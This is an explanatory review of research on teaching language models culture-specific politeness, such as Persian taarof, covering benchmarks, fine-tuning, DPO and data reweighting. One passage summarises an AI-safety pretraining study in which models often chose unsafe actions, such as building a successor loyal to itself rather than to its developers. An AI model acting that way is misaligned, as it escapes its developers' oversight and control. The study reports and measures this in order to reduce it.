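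| Translating into | Plain prompt | "Preserve the style" | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Japanese | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Japanese had the lowest score with the plain prompt and improved the most. But these scores are correlations, which show only whether more polite originals become more polite translations. If a translator made every message ruder by the same amount, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Bilingual raters also compared RASTA's translations with those from the style-preserving prompt, and said RASTA's kept the politeness better 61% of the time. This is a moderate advantage over the 50% expected by chance, and there were only three raters per language pair.

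RASTA also leaves the sender's speech act unchanged. If an American accepts an offer of coffee, a perfect translation into Persian is a politely worded acceptance, even where an Iranian would have declined.

### Teaching taarof to Llama 3

Gohari Sadr and colleagues compared three methods for teaching the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to make the right move as well as word it politely.

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples in the prompt for the model to imitate without retraining. In the TaarofBench study, the prompt contained 12 examples, one for each of the benchmark's topics.

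Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate suitable replies.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same scene, one suitable and one unsuitable, to make the suitable reply more likely relative to the unsuitable one.

The researchers used 345 of the 450 scenes for training and 105 for testing, and kept all variations of a scene in the same set. They built 532 training examples from the five tested models' replies and from suitable and unsuitable replies written by GPT-4, which they filtered by hand. The scene counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

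| | 78 scenes that call for taarof | 27 scenes that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.2% (29) | 63.0% (17) |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% (45) | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% (46) | 77.8% (21) |
| DPO | 79.5% (62) | 70.4% (19) |

Gohari Sadr and colleagues write that few-shot prompting lagged behind both kinds of fine-tuning, but supervised fine-tuning beat it by only one scene. DPO got 16 more scenes right than supervised fine-tuning, probably because it also trains the model on which replies to avoid. Llama 3's usual mistake is a warm acceptance, which would be a good reply in many other settings, and supervised fine-tuning never marks such a reply as wrong. In the scene where a professor points a student to the better chair, the student bowed, said thank you and sat down before DPO, but after it tells the professor, "You should sit first."

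Both kinds of fine-tuning also improved the model's results on scenes where taarof is out of place, so neither simply taught it to refuse everything. But those 27 scenes are variations on only nine situations.

The DPO result is close to the 81.8% that native Persian speakers scored, but it doesn't show that the model is nearly as good as they are. The native speakers answered a different selection of scenes. The 78 test scenes come from 26 original situations, and even if all 78 were independent, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. The test scenes may also call for the same rituals as the training scenes, such as declining an offer of help, so a model could do well by learning a few standard responses.

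GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also graded the results, so it might favour replies that resemble its own. Comparing each reply with a written expectation reduces this risk, but GPT-4's decisions can still be doubtful. In one scene, a grandfather offers his grandchild the front seat of the car. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 replied with a request to sit in the back to look out of the window, which GPT-4 marked wrong. After fine-tuning, it made the same request so as not to take the grandfather's seat, which GPT-4 marked right. An Iranian might well prefer the second reply, but both leave the better seat to the grandfather, as the written expectation required. The researchers report no separate check of the fine-tuned model's replies by native speakers.

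The trial therefore provides good evidence that a small model can learn to make specific ritual moves from a few hundred examples. It doesn't show that Iranians would find the replies natural, or that the model would stop making these moves when it should. Every scene was set in Iran, so it is unknown whether the fine-tuned model would also turn down coffee from a boss in the United States. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench as too narrow a test of how well a model fits a culture. The criticism is fair if the question is about Iranian culture as a whole. The narrow focus is useful for studying conversational norms because it makes the expected behaviour clear, but success on the benchmark can't be generalised to complaints, condolences or requests at work.

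### Teaching a model to tell settings apart

The Ohio problem calls for training examples in which the same choice has different right answers in different settings. In *CoCoA*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for names of people, foods and similar things. They trained models on the same pair of names in contexts with and without cultural clues. The models learned to prefer the name that fitted the clues, and to favour neither name when there were none. Across four models and ten language settings, a score for bias towards Western names fell from 43 to 24. Without clues, the models chose each kind of name about equally often. Politeness would need a slightly different design, because a model has to answer an offer of coffee even without clues, but training on matched scenes in Tehran and Ohio would follow the same principle.

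*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also changes the model's structure. It adds components to Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, to separate a text's content from explicit cultural information, such as idioms, honorifics and job titles, and implicit cultural information, such as tone, formality and indirectness. Training makes the model's representations of texts more similar when they come from the same culture and less similar when they don't. Further components combine the two kinds of cultural information, and a last one infers which culture the model's draft answer reflects. If that doesn't match the culture inferred from the input, the model revises the answer.

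This sounds close to what conversational norms require, but none of Shen and colleagues' four tests involved replying to anyone. CALM classified statements about cultures as true or false, sorted texts by the values they express, and detected hate speech and stereotypes. It outscored GPT-4 at detecting hate speech (83.7% against 78.2%) but not at classifying cultural statements (89.1 against 93.1 on a measure that combines two kinds of error). Removing the information about tone and indirectness lowered CALM's score on cultural statements only from 89.1 to 87.8. That information may matter more in conversation, where tone is most of the task. The main comparisons also leave out an ordinary Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on the same data, so they don't show how much the added structure contributed.

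### More text in the local language

If a model's manner reflects the English in its pretraining data, an obvious remedy is to use less English. Developers often do this by changing how frequently training draws on each language. If *q* is a language's share of the corpus, its share of training becomes proportional to

*q*^α, with α between 0 and 1

Setting α to 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and setting it to 0 gives every language an equal share. In Common Crawl, English has about 210 pages for every Hindi page. With α at 0.5, the ratio drops to about 14.5 to 1, the square root of 210.

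However, the method only repeats existing Hindi text, so the model is trained on each Hindi page about 14.5 times as often as each English one. If most of those pages are news reports, the model trains on the same reports repeatedly and still learns little about how Hindi speakers tease a cousin or stall a landlord.

Another option is to continue training a finished model on local text, which is how the Iranian company PartAI made Dorna from Llama 3. Dorna did no better than Llama 3 on taarof in English (40.7% against 41.7%) or in Persian (51.7% against 54.5%, calculated from the gains that Gohari Sadr and colleagues report). Both differences could be due to chance, so the extra Persian text didn't measurably help or harm.

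*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) found something similar with newer versions of both models. Its test has 315 questions covering superstitions, ceremonies and etiquette. In one part, the model is given a description of someone who follows or breaks a custom and must classify the behaviour as fitting Persian tradition or not. For example, the description might have young people stand up when an elderly aunt enters the room, or greet her warmly from their seats.

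| | Llama 3.1 8B | Dorna2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts behaviour that follows the custom | 63% | 91% |
| Rejects behaviour that breaks it | 73% | 30% |
| Answers factual questions correctly | 80% | 73% |
| Applies customs to new situations correctly | 53% | 54% |

Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that Persian training damaged the model's ability to recognise violations. But Dorna2 became more likely to say yes to everything, and that alone would raise the first row and lower the second. A standard measure separates this tendency from the ability to tell good behaviour from bad. It converts two rates into positions on a bell curve, *z*, and subtracts:

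*d*′ = *z*(share of good behaviour accepted) − *z*(share of bad behaviour accepted)

Llama 3.1 accepted 63% of the good behaviour and 27% of the bad, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well it told the two apart) of 0.94. Dorna2, the version trained further on Persian text, accepted 91% and 70%, which gives a d′ of 0.82. With 81 scenes of each kind, the difference in d′ could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that the Persian text made the model more likely to accept both good and bad behaviour in scenes about Persian customs, without improving its ability to tell them apart.

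The researchers suggest that Persian texts usually mention traditions with approval, and that the model therefore learned to approve of anything that sounded traditional. They did not examine the texts to check this. They also wrote the questions themselves, without testing them on a wider group of Iranians, and many of the questions have nothing to do with conversation.

An older Arabic example shows that local training can also narrow the gap between cultures without much improving a model's match with local people. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' survey answers with those of people in Egypt and the United States. Llama 2's chat model matched Americans at 63.1% and Egyptians at 46.3%. AceGPT, a version of Llama 2 adapted to Arabic, matched Americans at 52.8% and Egyptians at 47.8%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 5, almost entirely because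 AceGPT matched Americans less well. A developer who looked only at the gap would report a large reduction in skew, even though the match with Egyptians improved by only 1.5 points.

Local text may still help, but its type probably matters, and Dorna2's came from news, social media, literature and web pages in unstated proportions. *ADAB* (2026) tested models on classifying Arabic text as polite, neutral or impolite. MARBERT was the most accurate, at 91%, and *ADAB* attributes this to the model's earlier training on Arabic social media, which contains dialect and informal speech. However, MARBERT had also been trained on labelled examples of politeness, while the large language models it beat had not, so the comparison doesn't show how much the social media text helped. The test also measured only whether models can recognise politeness, which is easier than producing it.

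Dorna remains the most informative case among models built for one country or language because researchers gave its parent model the same test. Researchers have tested the Indian Krutrim-2 and the Japanese TinySwallow on honorifics, but without comparing them to their parent models. The multilingual Swiss model Apertus would be a good candidate for a larger test of conversational style.

### Looser filters and targeted additions

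Developers could also discard less of the text they collect. A filter that kept short lines in forum threads would preserve replies like "No, thanks" that C4's rules deleted. Dropping C4's list of rude words would bring back some African American English and some friendly swearing, but also more abuse and pornography. The gain would be small, though, because the list is only a small part of why African American English is scarce in C4.

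Adding training text that shows the desired behaviour may work better than adjusting the existing text. The best evidence comes from an experiment on AI safety rather than conversational norms. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text, with or without extra documents about AI systems. They asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action, such as whether to build a successor that is loyal to its developers or to itself. The ordinary model chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. Filtering out discussions of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up only about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%.

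The effect also extended to questions the added documents were not written to cover, where unsafe choices fell from 40% to 6%. It persisted through post-training, and most of it remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. If conversational norms respond the same way, a developer could add descriptions and examples of Iranian hospitality late in training, without rebuilding the corpus or removing any American text.

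That is still a guess, because choosing between two written actions is much simpler than holding a conversation, and a model trained on text saying that Iranians decline at first may still not do so itself. Models answering in English already seem to have learned more about taarof than they use. The remedy also takes a lot of computing, since each of these models required about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip.

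### Raters from more countries

*CARE* (2025) tested whether post-training a model on preference data about a culture improves its answers to questions about that culture. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 675 Chinese or 547 Arabic pairs of replies. Training only on pairs about foreign cultures lowered the model's scores on the local culture. Including local pairs raised the average score for Chinese culture from 4.69 to 4.87 and for Arab culture from 2.98 to 3.50. A mixture of local and foreign pairs worked best.

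This is encouraging for developers who want to recruit raters in more countries, but the questions tested cultural knowledge rather than manners. Raters can also choose only among the replies they see, as the work on Community Alignment showed. The taarof trial avoided this problem because the researchers made sure suitable replies were available, partly by having GPT-4 write some to match a stated expectation.

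Instructions to raters matter too. Raters in Tehran who are asked to reward "helpful and polite" replies may apply the standard they associate with foreign software. As with politeness ratings, the question should specify who is speaking to whom.

### Where suitable conversations could come from

Every remedy based on data needs examples of people talking to one another, but most conversation is never written down. Even for English, Flöck's comparison of written and spoken requests relied on 260 natural requests from each country. Private messages would be a far richer source, but people didn't write them for companies to train on. Novels and film scripts contain plenty of dialogue, but their writers choose it for effect and may omit everyday courtesies that would make a scene dull.

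Web pages in the local language may be machine translations, which are a poor substitute for text written by native speakers. Havaldar, Stein and colleagues found that translations from English cluster near neutral politeness. On their scale from 0 to 1, politeness scores had a standard deviation of 0.20 for messages written by Japanese speakers and 0.09 for translated messages. Japanese training data drawn from such pages would therefore contain few of the most deferential or rudest messages.

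Developers can instead have a model write the missing conversations, but these may reflect the model's own norms. Shen and colleagues criticise CulturePark, a dataset of simulated conversations between people from different cultures, for lacking the grounding and diversity of real communication. If a model tends to accept offers at once, the Iranians in its conversations may do so too, and another model trained on those conversations will learn the mistake as authentic Persian.

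GPT-4's replies were useful in the taarof trial because people had specified the right behaviour and checked the results by hand. People can do that for 532 examples, but not for the nearly 15 million documents that Tice and colleagues generated. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to have native speakers write and check a few hundred dialogues for fine-tuning. Those dialogues should include scenes where the ritual would be wrong, and other native speakers should judge the resulting replies.
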